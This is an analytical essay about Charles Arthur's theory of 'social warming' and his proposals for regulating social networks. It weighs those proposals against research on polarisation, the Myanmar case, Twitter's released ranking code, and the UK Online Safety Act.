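# Charles Arthur on regulating social media platforms and algorithms

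## Who Charles Arthur is and what harm he wants regulated

Charles Arthur is a British journalist who has written about science and technology for more than thirty years. He began on a computer newspaper and a business magazine, moved to New Scientist and then the Independent, and was technology editor of the Guardian from 2005 to 2014. According to his literary agency, PEW Literary, he held a visiting fellowship in 2018 at Cambridge University's Technology and Democracy project, where he studied how time online affects people's opinions. His book about this, *Social Warming* (2021), followed one on the technology industry and another on hacking. He discusses regulating social networks in *Social Warming*, in interviews about it, in a newsletter of the same name, and in the comments on his link blog, The Overspill.

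The newsletter carries Arthur's own essays. Reletter's directory entry, *Social Warming by Charles Arthur*, lists 124 issues, the latest from about late 2025. The Overspill is much longer but a weaker guide to his opinions, because nearly all the words in it are other people's. Each edition has roughly ten links. Under each headline he usually quotes an extract from the article, and he often adds a remark of a sentence or two. The Overspill had reached its thousandth edition by February 2019, and *Start Up No.2701* (Arthur, 2026) still used the same format in July 2026. He adopted the format because he saw no point in rewriting good work that he could link to, according to One Man and His Blog's *Lessons from 1000 editions of a links newsletter* (2019). A link shows that he thought a story worth noticing, but not that he agreed with it.

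In March 2017, Arthur quoted in *Start Up* a Guardian article by Alex Hern, who wrote that YouTube was bad at categorising videos and that the consequences grew more serious as the site grew. Arthur agreed ("That's it, in a nutshell") and added that Google gained by treating a child of 13 like someone nearly 18, since it could then advertise to both. His longer opinions tend to appear elsewhere. In *Start Up No.2364*, Arthur (2025) told readers to expect a piece on fact-checking in that Friday's newsletter.

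### How social warming works

Arthur uses the term "social warming" for the gradual rise in anger and division caused by many small interactions on social networks. He explained the mechanism most fully in his book and in an interview with the Canadian outlet The Hub in about September 2022.

A social network makes money by selling advertising, so its business depends on engagement, meaning the time and activity that users give it. Software called a ranking algorithm selects and orders the posts each user sees. Computer scientists call such software a recommender system, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes it as the engine of Facebook and YouTube. The system uses past behaviour to identify which posts keep people on the site, and it shows more posts like them whether or not they are accurate. In AI and Faith's 2021 *An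 Interview with Charles Arthur on the “Social Warming” of Truth*, Arthur said that social media filters for attention and not for truth, and compared the result to a fight in the street, which people also stop to watch.

Arthur also argues that outrage holds attention better than almost anything else. He told The Hub that the book cites a scientific paper to this effect, and he offered an evolutionary explanation. He said early humans needed their tribe in order to eat, and a tribe used outrage to single out members who broke its rules. That explanation is hard to test, but his argument requires only that outrage holds attention now. He emphasized "scissor statements", a term from a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander for a sentence that splits any group of readers into two camps with no middle position. One of his examples was the phrase "critical race theory", which he said provokes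 strong feelings in people who do not know what it means. No compromise can settle such an argument, so it can continue for as long as people keep posting.

In the last step, anger accumulates as people who see an infuriating post write angry replies, which the ranking algorithm can then show to others. Arthur thought this also affected politics, because politicians with extreme views attract more followers than those who look for compromise. He told AI and Faith that it affected journalism too, since even good reporters rush stories onto Twitter before checking them. Through politicians and the press, social warming affects people who never open the apps. His most striking example was Ethiopia, where very few people had internet access, but those in power watched Facebook closely and the few who were online passed on what they read to everyone else.

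Arthur says that nobody planned this. "There's no intentionality in that sense, it's an accident," he told The Hub. The algorithms "don't know" that they are selecting outrage, he said, and only detect that certain posts keep people on the site. He contrasted them with Quora, whose designers built it to get questions answered, and where he saw none of the same behaviour. This is an impression, not a measurement, but it shows that he blames the goal a company sets for its software. He also described two automated systems at Facebook to AI and Faith. One encouraged people to join groups and generated pages and greetings for them, while the other looked for terrorist content to remove. The first worked better than the second, he said, so Facebook generated business pages for terrorists.

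The harm began by accident, but Arthur does not excuse the companies for letting it continue. In an *Excerpt* from the book's chapter on regulation, he quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, as saying in 2016 that people built planes first and saw to flight safety afterwards. Zuckerberg was talking about artificial intelligence, but Arthur thought the remark captured how network executives treated their responsibilities in general. He accuses the companies of neglect, because they pursued growth and ignored any harm they could deny.

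### The comparison with global warming

Arthur told The Hub that the name "social warming" came to him from the 2016 American election, in which the Trump campaign used Facebook to target particular states and tiny fractions of the vote decided the result. A small change with a large effect reminded him of ice turning to water. He also thought of drivers who think one trip to the supermarket cannot matter. Each irritated post is similarly trivial, but their combined effect is significant. He stressed to AI and Faith that this happens slowly, just as a pan of water looks much the same until it boils.

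The climate comparison shows well how individually harmless acts can add up to harm, and why appealing to each user's restraint would achieve little. The election example fits less well. A tiny shift in votes can decide a close contest because the contest is close, which does not show that a society has a boiling point. Climate scientists can also measure temperature, but Arthur's "social temperature" has no agreed unit, so nobody can say how far it has risen or how much of the rise is due to social networks.

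The most important part of the comparison for his views on regulation is who bears the harm. An externality is harm from a business that falls on people other than the business and its customers, as the damage from carbon emissions falls on people who never bought the fuel. Arthur wrote that the networks had grown rich while everyone else bore "measurable costs to society", and that the effects on democracy alone were enough to warrant oversight. He also compared the platforms' scale with the size of their staff. At the time of writing, about 1.8 billion people logged into Facebook each day and the company employed fewer than 60,000, or more than 30,000 daily users for every employee.

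This reasoning justifies state action without proof that anyone meant harm. A company that does not bear the consequences of the anger it produces has little reason to produce less of it, and would risk losing attention to its rivals if it did. The argument is weakest for users' own annoyance, because they chose to open the app, and much stronger for people who have never had an account but live with the political results.

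### Myanmar

Arthur's main example is Myanmar. He acknowledged to The Hub that nobody can observe the same society with and without social networks, but he thought Myanmar came close because it had almost no internet until about 2010. *Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant* (Samet, Arriola and Matanock, 2025) puts internet use there at 0.25 percent of the population in 2010 and more than a quarter by 2016, with about 95 percent of those users on Facebook. On Arthur's account, hostility between ethnic groups was latent until smartphones and Facebook arrived, and then it spiralled. In 2016 and 2017 the army killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove out nearly a million.

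A UN fact-finding mission examined Facebook's part in this. In March 2018 its chair, Marzuki Darusman, said that social media had played a "determining role", a phrase that Time and many other outlets repeated. The mission was more careful in its full report to the UN Human Rights Council that September. It described the role of social media as significant, and Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It judged the company's response "slow and ineffective". But it said that the extent to which posts had led to actual violence still needed independent and thorough examination, and it regretted that Facebook could not supply data on hate speech in the country.

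Irving (2018) reports in *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* that Facebook admitted it had been "too slow to act" and removed 18 accounts and 52 pages. Irving, a scholar of international law, doubted that removals would be enough while the platform's algorithms gave more visibility to posts that drew on anger and fear, a diagnosis close to Arthur's. In *Meta in Myanmar, Part I*, Erin Kissane counts six years of increasingly desperate warnings to the company, which supports Arthur's charge of neglect.

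The claim that nobody intended the outcome fits Facebook far better than it fits Myanmar. The UN Human Rights Council received evidence of decades of state-backed stigma against the Rohingya, and of an army that actively nurtured dehumanising language. Later work showed the army's role on Facebook more clearly. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) covers 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017. The investigators concluded that the military was behind dozens of seemingly unrelated pages and had spread hatred in a "systematic and coordinated" way, according to The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). A ranking algorithm may well have carried this propaganda further, but the propaganda did not start with ordinary users' small irritations adding up.

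Samet and colleagues go further and question whether Facebook made the population more hostile at all. In 2018 they surveyed a representative sample of 4,280 people and asked whether it was acceptable to work with, live near or marry someone of another ethnicity or religion. Intolerance was high everywhere but highest among the people who were least online, and heavier Facebook use was not associated with greater intolerance. They also point out that the army ran similar campaigns against the Rohingya in 1978 and in 1991–92. The survey does not exonerate Facebook, because Facebook users were younger, more urban and better educated than other citizens, which may explain their tolerance, and because a survey of attitudes cannot show whether the platform helped the army organise or justify what it did. But it is evidence against the simplest version of Arthur's story, in which time on Facebook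 turned ordinary people against their neighbours.

### Does time online make people more radical?

Arthur's own data come from his time at Cambridge. He told The Hub that he "did some polling" and found that the people who spent the most time online held the most radical political positions. He gave no sample size, question wording or figures. Even if the pattern is solid, it has at least three possible explanations. Time online may make people radical, people with radical views may go online more to argue and find allies, or something else, such as age or free time, may cause both. Arthur called the finding "an interesting fact" and built on it with his beliefs about ranking algorithms. He treated it as little more than a reason to suspect a cause, though PEW Literary describes the research as about how time online "polarised" opinions, which implies that time online was the cause.

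Other research is divided. Irving cites a study of anti-refugee violence in Germany which suggested that Facebook had made ordinary people more prone to xenophobic attacks. RUSI's *Social Media and Social Problems* reports a finding by the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro that polarisation in the United States was rising most in the groups that used the internet and social media least. A survey of 2,557 British adults in the summer of 2022, published in Ofcom's *Annex 3*, found social media users no more polarised over Brexit than users of traditional media, although Ofcom listed this among the exceptions in its results. Arthur uses Brexit as one example of how far the networks reach. In 2025 the research institute NatCen still described the link between social media and polarisation as disputed.

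Arthur could reply to the unfavourable surveys that social warming spreads through politicians, journalists and conversation to people who are not on the networks. If so, comparing users with non-users would understate its effect, because both groups would be affected. But the same spreading would also blur any comparison between heavy and light users, which is the comparison his own polling made. It would also make the theory harder to refute, since even anger growing fastest among the elderly and the offline would be consistent with it.

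### His verdict on social media

Arthur's overall judgement of social media is surprisingly mild compared with his book's forceful argument. When The Hub asked whether societies would have been better off without it, he said that he went back and forth, and answered "mostly good, but not entirely good". Twitter had been "absolutely fantastic" for him as a journalist because it led him to sources he might never have found, and the networks had helped families stay in touch. But he also saw "little pockets" of serious damage, citing Myanmar, Kenya, and the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

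The view that the harm occurs in pockets is hard to reconcile with the 2021 book, in which Arthur wrote that the warming effect was "observable everywhere". Nor did he drop the theory after giving this milder verdict. In the newsletter's latest issue on Reletter, from about late 2025, he described social networks "as currently configured" as inevitably leading people to clash. The two positions are compatible if he thinks that the everyday effect is real but tolerable, and that it does grave harm where there is already a conflict. He has not put it that way himself. The difference matters for policy because a rule for every network in every country needs more support than a rule for places at risk.

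Arthur told The Hub that it was too early to know whether the good years of social networks were already over or people were going through a bad phase before they learned to use them well. He did not think governments should wait to find out, because it was "better to be safe than sorry". The argument has some force, because a parliament can repeal a rule that proves unnecessary, whereas nobody can undo a massacre. But state control of the networks is also dangerous. Arthur himself said that the Ethiopian government would cut off the internet when it suspected that people were using it to organise politically.

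## Limits on size, slower sharing and responsibility for adverts

Arthur's most drastic proposal is a legal limit on how many users one social network may have. The regulation chapter of his 2021 book is called "Cutting the Problem Down to Size". In an interview published by The Hub on 19 September 2022, he suggested a limit of about 250 million users, which he took to be roughly the size of Twitter, and called the choice arbitrary. Facebook could then cover the United States and Canada, he said, but it would have to start a new network in Europe and another "in the Pacific or something".

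Arthur left the details of the cap open. The United States and Canada have about 370 million people between them, so a full network might have to turn newcomers away, and India would need several networks. The number of networks also depends on how users are counted. By his book's figures, Facebook's 1.8 billion daily users would need eight networks, while the three billion people who used Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp in a month would need at least twelve. The cap would change very little if people on one network could read and answer posts on another, and Arthur did not say whether they could.

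### How a cap differs from a break-up

The book also considers breaking up the technology companies, as the US Supreme Court ordered for the oil company Standard Oil in 1911. Supporters argue that Facebook bought rivals it should have had to compete with. In her essay for the Wall Street Journal collection *How to Fix Social Media* (Klobuchar, Clegg and colleagues, 2021), the US senator Amy Klobuchar cites a 2008 email in which Zuckerberg wrote that "it is better to buy than compete". A break-up changes who owns a business, but Facebook would still have 1.8 billion people logging in each day if it had to sell Instagram and WhatsApp.

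Arthur's cap would divide the users instead. In his example, Facebook itself sets up the new regional networks, so one company could apparently own them all. He also spoke of limiting the size of "these companies", which would be a stricter rule, but he did not develop the idea.

In the same collection, another senator, Josh Hawley, proposed nearly the opposite, that people should be able to reach Facebook's users through a different provider, as phone customers can call people on other carriers. That would keep the single huge network but end Zuckerberg's sole control of it. Hawley's plan would not address Arthur's main worry, which is the huge network itself.

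Critics of a break-up doubted that more competition would help. NetLingo (2019) quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who predicted "fiercer wars for our attention and data" between the new companies. Arthur's theory gives him reason to agree, because smaller rivals funded by advertising would still train their ranking algorithms to increase engagement. Regional networks might avoid fiercer competition, since they would not compete for the same people, but the cap would not change their goal of increasing engagement.

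### The arithmetic behind the cap

Arthur wants to limit the size of social networks because he thinks the difficulty of content moderation, the work of finding and removing or limiting posts that break the rules, grows faster than the network does. He measures the difficulty by the number of possible interactions. A network of n users has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each user can interact with n − 1 others and halving the product avoids counting every pair twice. Doubling a network from 100 users to 200 therefore roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, from 4,950 to 19,900.

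He was less precise when he spoke to The Hub. He said that going from 100 to 200 users took the interactions from 1,000 to 4,000, "or 4 million", and called this geometric growth. Strictly, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of users, which is much slower than geometric growth. But he was right about the fourfold increase, and his argument depends only on that.

By the same formula, three billion users on one network make about 4.5 quintillion possible pairs. If a regulator capped networks at 250 million users and divided these users into twelve separate networks, the total would fall to about 375 quadrillion, one twelfth as many.

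The effect on groups would be even greater, although Arthur did not calculate it. He worried about people in Tonga, Canada and Estonia joining up to harass somebody in Brazil, which takes at least four people. If a network were divided into twelve equal parts, about one in 1,728 of the possible groups of four would have all its members in the same part. So for harassment by scattered strangers, the case for a cap is stronger than his figures suggest.

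### Does size make moderation harder?

The number of possible pairs of users is a poor measure of a moderator's work, because almost none of those pairs ever become contacts. Scientific American reports that the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar studied several thousand Facebook users and found that people still have no more than about 150 significant contacts. If everyone has 150 such contacts, doubling the number of users only doubles the number of contacts. Moderators also review posts, and three billion people would presumably write about as many posts on twelve networks as on one.

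Arthur's best reply would be that the trouble comes from strangers, whom the ranking algorithm can bring together even if they would never have met otherwise. A person can read only so many posts in a day, but a larger network gives the algorithm more posts to choose from, and so a better chance of finding one that will infuriate that reader. This extends Arthur's reasoning, and he has not said it himself. On this argument, the cap would limit the posts the algorithm can choose from, but it would not reduce the number that moderators have to check.

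His simpler claim that small networks are easier to moderate has some support. The programmer Dan Luu argues that a single moderator, often part-time, can moderate a service larger than Facebook was in its earliest days better than Facebook does today. Talking Points Memo's *The Economics That Define Social Media* similarly argues that a platform's costs stay manageable while it supplies only software and bandwidth, but rise far faster once it tries to control what people post. Neither is a controlled comparison, and small communities may be calmer because their members share an interest or know the moderator.

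Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since conceded part of Arthur's point. When it loosened its moderation rules in 2025, it said its complex systems were making "too many mistakes" and were often slow to correct them (quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta's New Content Moderation Policies*). Arthur could cite this as evidence that a network of billions is unmanageable, but Meta concluded that it should moderate less.

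Being smaller does not make a company hire more moderators. Arthur used Twitter as his model of an acceptable size, but it was more thinly staffed than Facebook. By the figures in his book, Twitter had 190 million daily users and a little over 5,000 staff, or about 37,000 users per employee. Facebook had just over 30,000 users per employee, and its staff also ran Instagram and WhatsApp.

### What the cap would miss

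Twitter is also an awkward benchmark because a limit set at its own size would not have restricted it. Yet Arthur told The Hub that Twitter's users pick a "main character" to hate each day, and compared the victim to somebody in the stocks. He could answer that a parliament is free to choose a lower number, since he never claimed that 250 million was a scientific threshold. But he offered no method for choosing one, and a company could reasonably ask why its 250-millionth user was harmless and the next was not.

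Myanmar is a harder case, because its population is less than a quarter of the limit. A regional Facebook could have included everyone in the country and carried the same army propaganda. Perhaps a company forced to run a separate Asian network would have hired more staff who could read Burmese, but the cap would not have required it to.

Splitting a platform into regional networks would cut the links between continents, but most of Arthur's political examples took place within one country. The people who spread the "Stop the Steal" claim after the 2020 American election would all still have been on the same North American network. A split would help most against foreign interference, which he singles out in his book as a reason for oversight, because a government outside the region could no longer reach American voters from accounts on its own network. It could still try to open false accounts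 on the American one.

Arthur himself raised the problem of small sites. He told The Hub about Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users had harassed people for years and which seemed to have closed shortly before the interview. He said small networks without moderation could be "very harmful", but claimed that a network's effects would usually be minimal if it was both well moderated and not too large. That is a reasonable answer, but it means the cap cannot work alone, because some other rule would have to require smaller networks to moderate.

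The lawyer Joel Wertheimer rejects the focus on size. Read's *Platform Temperance* quotes his comparison with the tobacco industry, where the problem was that cigarettes were too cheap, not that large firms charged too much. Governments responded by taxing cigarettes and regulating their use. Wertheimer thinks social media likewise needs regulation as a harmful product, and that the platforms are "not so much a problem because they are big". This approach fits Arthur's account of externalities better than a cap on size does, because a tax or a safety rule applies to the harmful activity at any scale.

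Limiting the audience of each message might also meet Arthur's concern more directly. The writer Robin Sloan proposes that nobody needs more than 10,000 people to read their words within twenty minutes. With that limit, a network could have any number of members, but an angry post could not reach millions of them in an afternoon. The limit would also slow urgent warnings and breaking news, which matters to Arthur, a journalist who valued Twitter for finding sources. Still, it would have applied to Twitter and in Myanmar, and a cap of 250 million users would have done nothing in either case. The EU takes a milder approach, using the number of users to decide which platforms have extra duties without forbidding any of them to grow.

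### Changing how posts spread

Arthur also suggests less drastic remedies: hiring more moderators, removing "like" counts and timestamps from posts, and making posts harder to share. These changes could plausibly reduce social warming. People can see from a public like count which insults succeeded, and from a timestamp that a quarrel is still going on. Making posts harder to share gives an angry reader time to reconsider.

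Arthur accepts that such changes have drawbacks. In one of the book's examples, Facebook filled a counterterrorism researcher's friend suggestions with extremists after the researcher looked up an Islamist insurgency in the Philippines. Arthur asked whether Facebook could pause suggestions that might connect extremists with recruits, even if some ordinary people then had to look harder for a local running club. He plainly thought this would be worthwhile. The runners would lose a few minutes, but a single recruitment may lead to deaths, so the pause could be justified even if it rarely prevented one.

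Arthur told The Hub that moderators should stop people from dehumanising others or encouraging harassment, but not from arguing. He would allow a dispute over whether the coronavirus came from a laboratory, for instance, but step in when people dehumanised the scientists who worked there. He called these "fairly easy lines to draw". They are harder to draw in a quarrel where each side regards the other's ordinary vocabulary as dehumanising, and scissor statements produce many such quarrels.

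In *How to Fix Social Media*, Clay Shirky, who writes about the internet's social effects, gives a fuller argument for slowing the spread of posts. He borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, emotional thinking and slow deliberation, and reasons that the faster a post spreads, the more likely it is that people are sharing it out of emotion. Shirky also wants smaller groups, and he notes that people are already moving to group chats by choice.

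The best test of making sharing harder is a field experiment on Facebook, which Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) describe in *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*. For three months around the 2020 American election, they randomly assigned some consenting users in the United States to feeds with no reshared posts. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could attribute later differences between the groups to the change, which Arthur's own polling could not do.

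Guess and colleagues report that users with altered feeds saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about the news. But the researchers found no detectable effect on users' political beliefs or opinions.

This result partly supports Arthur, because reshares increased engagement and exposed people to untrustworthy material they would not otherwise have seen. It also counts against him, because users without reshares saw more uncivil content, according to an account in Science quoted in Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*. The posts that replaced the reshared ones were ruder, which should concern anyone who wants to lower the social temperature at least as much as false news does.

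In one related experiment, researchers showed people their Facebook and Instagram feeds with the newest posts first instead of in the usual ranking. In another, they cut posts from politically like-minded sources by a third. People with chronological feeds reported no significant change in polarisation or other key attitudes. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), Andrew Guess said that ranking and viral sharing substantially shape what people see, but that there was "limited evidence" of an effect on their politics away from the platform.

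These findings count against the idea that a feed quickly makes its reader more extreme. They count less against social warming, which Arthur expects to work slowly and often indirectly. The experiments altered only some users' feeds, so a politician who gained attention by posting something outrageous could still have it shared by nearly everyone on Facebook. If a law made sharing harder for everyone, that politician might stop posting such things, and no experiment on a small part of the audience could detect that change. Even so, removing reshares completely is a stronger measure than making sharing harder, so anyone proposing the weaker measure has to rely on society-wide effects that nobody has yet measured.

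### Responsibility for adverts

Arthur told The Hub that newspapers, radio and television had responsibility for the adverts they carried, and he saw no reason why a company should escape it by operating on the internet. This argument does not depend on a network's size or on how its software ranks posts. Networks are paid to show adverts, unlike the ordinary posts that users supply for free. He thought the responsibility was greater still for political adverts, because they affect democracy.

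Arthur found Facebook's "hands-off approach" to political advertising "really strange". Facebook used outside organisations to check contested claims by ordinary users but exempted politicians. In 2019 it refused a request from Joe Biden's campaign to take down a Trump advert about Biden. Cato Unbound compares this with the policies of Facebook's rivals. Twitter stopped running political adverts, a decision Arthur praised, and Google stopped selling political adverts aimed at very small groups of voters.

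Adriel Hampton, a Californian marketer, soon showed how odd the exemption was. Facebook's fact-checkers had twice stopped his political action committee from running an advert that falsely suggested the Republican senator Lindsey Graham supported the Green New Deal, a left-wing climate plan. Hampton registered as a politician because politicians could run such adverts, Newcomb (2019) reports in *Facebook's Lack of Ad Fact Checking Is a 'Blank Check' for Politicians*. Facebook kept the exemption the following January but promised American users a setting to reduce the number of political adverts they saw, according to Newcomb (2020) in *Facebook's Political Ad Policy Puts the Burden on Users, Not Candidates*. The setting does not help people who never see a false advert but are affected by the election result.

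Zuckerberg defended the policy in a speech in October 2019. He said Facebook kept political adverts in a public archive, which no television station or newspaper did. Popular Information's *Open season* replies that a company worth $500 billion could afford to have people review political adverts before they ran. Arthur took the same view of moderation in general. He agreed it was expensive, "but that's not a reason not to do it". An archive helps journalists find false adverts, but usually only after voters have seen them.

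Arthur's comparison with older media is less helpful for political adverts than he suggested. British law bans paid political adverts on television and radio, while American law forbids broadcasters to censor adverts by candidates for office, so broadcasters in neither country decide whether a candidate's paid claim is true. Twitter's ban resembled the British rule, and Facebook's exemption was close to the American one. In *How to Fix Social Media*, the writer Nicholas Carr would treat the platforms as broadcasters and make them accountable for everything they carry. Arthur's argument is based on payment, so it does not extend to unpaid posts.

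In his Guardian review of the book, Steven Poole objected that companies funded by advertising cannot police misleading claims consistently. This is a serious objection to leaving the matter to the companies, since they lose money on every advert they reject. It has less force against a legal duty, because a large enough fine would make running a misleading advert cost more than rejecting it. But fines would not settle what counts as misleading, and a company afraid of being fined might refuse any political claim that an opponent disputed. Large parties could still advertise elsewhere, but a new candidate with little money might lose the cheapest way to reach voters.

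A duty could begin with deceptions that can be identified without judging a policy. In September 2019 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found Conservative Party adverts on Facebook that linked to a BBC article under the headline "£14 billion pound cash boost for schools". The BBC's own headline gave no such figure, and Facebook let advertisers rewrite the headlines of pages they linked to. Facebook deactivated the adverts after the discovery, as Full Fact recounts in *It can't be left to Facebook to safeguard our democracy* (2019). To reject them beforehand, it would only have had to compare the two headlines.

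## Regulating outcomes, and the British and European laws

A ranking algorithm is much harder for a regulator to check than an advert, which the regulator can read. People who want to regulate social networks disagree about whether seeing the software would help. The Hub asked Arthur about this in September 2022, citing Elon Musk, who had called for more openness about algorithms and bought Twitter the following month. Arthur thought opening the algorithms would achieve nothing. If governments were going to act, he said, it made more sense to "try to legislate around the outcomes".

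### Why Arthur would not inspect the code

His objection comes from how companies build this software. Engineers train a machine learning system on records of what users did before, rather than writing a rule that places an insulting post above a kind one. The training produces a huge set of numbers that together determine the ranking. Arthur said that nobody can open such a system and follow its workings, as one might watch a mouse run through a maze. He compared the attempt to asking people how they reached a decision, which they often cannot explain.

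He also compared social networks' software with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI let anyone download as a file of about four gigabytes. Arthur thought an expert could just about work out how it learns to draw, but nobody could quite say why one prompt produced one picture and another prompt a slightly different one. He called the software behind social networks "far more complicated" and dismissed the idea of an "army of geeks" puzzling over it for the government, saying they would produce nothing that officials could use.

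Stable Diffusion is a good example of a public system that people can't understand by reading it, but anyone with a copy can test it. A researcher could ask it for a thousand pictures of a doctor, count the men, and report a bias without knowing which of the model's parameters caused it. Arthur's argument therefore counts against trying to understand a ranking algorithm by reading it, but not against letting outsiders experiment on one. He partly accepted this, since he said companies could "tune" these systems and people could look at the results.

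### What Twitter's code revealed

Musk soon provided a test of the argument when Twitter published much of the code behind its recommendations on 31 March 2023. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan analysed it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. For each post, the system predicts how likely a user is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top of the feed.

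Twitter did not publish the trained models that make these predictions, or the user data behind them, because that would have violated its users' privacy. Outsiders therefore could not run the system or find out why a particular post had reached a particular person. Narayanan considers the data much more important than the code, since two different algorithms trained on the same data generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. In Fortune's *Elon Musk open source Twitter algorithm gets cheers, jeers, confusion* (2023), a former Twitter executive called it "completely dishonest" to release the code without the data.

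Readers of Twitter's code could not work out the effect of even its simplest rule, which multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Doubling a score does not double the audience, because users' reactions change what the system shows next. Only Twitter could have measured the effect.

So far this supports Arthur. But Twitter also released the weights in its formula, which no major platform had done before. A predicted reply counted for far more than a predicted like, and an angry reply presumably counted as much as a friendly one. This fits Arthur's account of how outrage spreads, but other parts of the formula fit it less well. Twitter gave a heavy weight to signs that a user did not want to see a post, and Narayanan found no apparent reward for posts that merely made people pause.

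Twitter stored the weights outside the code because engineers adjusted them so often, and it had to publish them separately. Arthur had told The Hub that the thing to ask companies was "what is it that you're actually trying to achieve here?", and a list of weights is about as exact an answer as a company can give. A law could require platforms to disclose the list and every change to it. This modest form of transparency would avoid his objection, because officials can understand a list of weights without understanding the models.

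The 2023 code soon fell out of date, according to an Engadget report in Slashdot's *X's New Algorithm Will Be Made Open Source in Seven Days*. In January 2026 the company, by then called X, published a replacement based on the design of Grok-1, a language model from Musk's AI company. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the new system ranks posts by predicted engagement and uses no hand-designed features. Officials would learn even less from reading its code than from reading the old code, although the system's goal is just as clear.

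### Which outcomes could a law use?

Arthur admitted that regulating outcomes would also be difficult. "How do you measure engagement?" he asked, and he could only suggest asking the companies. They record engagement in great detail, but engagement is not the same as harm, since a gripping lecture also keeps people on a site. A government that found anger rising would still have to work out how much one platform had caused, and how much came from an election, a war or a rival platform.

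Narrower outcomes are more practical, although Arthur did not propose any. A regulator could estimate how often users see illegal posts, how long victims of harassment wait for help, or how many children come across pornography. It would have to collect some of the figures itself, because a company could reduce the number of harassment reports by hiding the report button. People would also have to agree on which posts are harmful before anyone could count them.

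### Where moderators should draw the line

Arthur answered with the distinction he had drawn over the laboratory-leak theory, between disputing an idea and dehumanising or harassing people. He applied it to British opponents of lockdown too. He said their opposition might have been harmful, but these were "honestly held views" and fine to discuss. He found misinformation harder. He thought the networks were best placed to judge it, because their "helicopter view" lets them see whether automated accounts or real people are pushing a claim.

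In February 2021 Facebook banned claims that the virus was man-made. It lifted the ban that May, after expert opinion had become less certain. This approach would have avoided the reversal, because moderators would not have ruled on the laboratory theory.

One of Arthur's examples shows how hard the line is to apply. He said the problem comes when people call one side "fascistic" or "evil". People use such words in ordinary politics, sometimes as a considered judgement. In *How do you solve a problem like social media?*, Jayanetti calls the owner of X a fascist while arguing that Britain regulates social media too weakly. A moderator who took Arthur literally might have to remove that essay, though it shares many of his concerns.

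Harassment is no easier to define. The journalist James Ball points out that it is hard to say what counts as an online "pile-on", or to tell whether the person who started one meant to. Ten thousand critical replies in an afternoon may be unbearable for the recipient, even if no single reply breaks a rule. Companies also leave much of the moderation to software, and Hale objects in *The Speech Cut* that the same system processes ironic posts and real threats while taking little account of context.

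These difficulties are tolerable when only a platform's own rules set the line. A moderator can hide a post or slow its spread, and a mistake does limited damage. The difficulties become more serious when a government can fine a company for leaving the wrong post up, because the company then has a reason to remove doubtful posts too. The lawyer Graham Smith (2023) argued in *The Pocket Online Safety Bill* that the British law would regulate users' speech indirectly in this way.

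### The Online Safety Act

Arthur told The Hub that legislators were "just about getting hold of this". The EU adopted its Digital Services Act (DSA) the next month, and the UK passed its Online Safety Act in October 2023. There is no known comment by Arthur on either law, though The Overspill may well contain one. Any comparison between these laws and his proposals is therefore inferred from his general arguments.

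The British Act covers search engines and services where users can see what other users post, from Facebook to hobby forums. The encyclopedia entry *Online Safety Act 2023* lists its main duties. Every service must assess the risk of illegal content and deal with it, give users a way to report content and seek redress, take account of free expression and privacy, and keep records. Services that children are likely to use must also assess the risks to children and protect them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company £18 million or 10 percent of its global revenue, whichever is greater. It also charges companies fees to cover the cost of regulating them.

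Ofcom publishes codes of practice, and a company that follows them counts as complying with the Act. So Ofcom mostly judges a company's precautions, whereas Arthur wanted outcomes to be judged. A platform could take every recommended step and still be an angry place. But companies know in advance what they must do, and Ofcom does not have to prove that a particular platform caused a particular harm.

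The Act also leaves out most of what Arthur means by social warming, since adults can infuriate one another without breaking any law. An earlier version of the Bill would have required large platforms to address content that was legal but harmful to adults. Ministers decided to drop this requirement, though Nadine Dorries, a former culture secretary, said there was "absolutely no reason" to change the Bill, according to PoliticsHome's *Nadine Dorries Says New Culture Secretary "Doesn't Understand" Online Safety Bill*. The legal scholars Harbinja and Leiser had argued that a duty of care was the wrong tool for policing expression, especially legal expression. Parliament removed the requirement before passing the Act.

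In their place, the Act requires the largest services to offer adults tools for filtering out some kinds of content, including abuse about race or religion. This part of the Act comes closest to Arthur's line on dehumanising speech, but it leaves the decision to each user. Someone who filters out abuse will be less upset by it, but other users will still see it. Ofcom was still consulting on the extra duties for these services in July 2026, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*.

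Protection for children has moved faster. Since 25 July 2025, platforms that host pornography have had to use "highly effective" age checks (Antoniou, 2025, *Implementation of age verification requirements under the Online Safety Act 2023*). In September 2026 Ofcom fined the pornography site Xgroovy £700,000 for failing to do so, and another £30,000 for answering a request for information late. It fined First Time Videos £80,000, which the company paid before blocking British users. Ofcom also opened an investigation into Pornhub's age checks that month, Reed Smith reports. These cases show that Ofcom will enforce the Act, but they have little to do with ranking algorithms or public anger.

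### Is the Act working?

The most visible early result was a rush to avoid the checks by using virtual private networks (VPNs), which make British users appear to be in another country, where the checks do not apply. *Didn't Take Long To Reveal The UK's Online Safety Act Is Exactly*, a Techdirt article whose headline calls the act the failure that critics had predicted, cites a rise of 1,800 percent in British sign-ups to one such service, Proton VPN. The figure does not separate children from adults, and many of the new customers may have been adults who did not want to give a pornography site their passport details.

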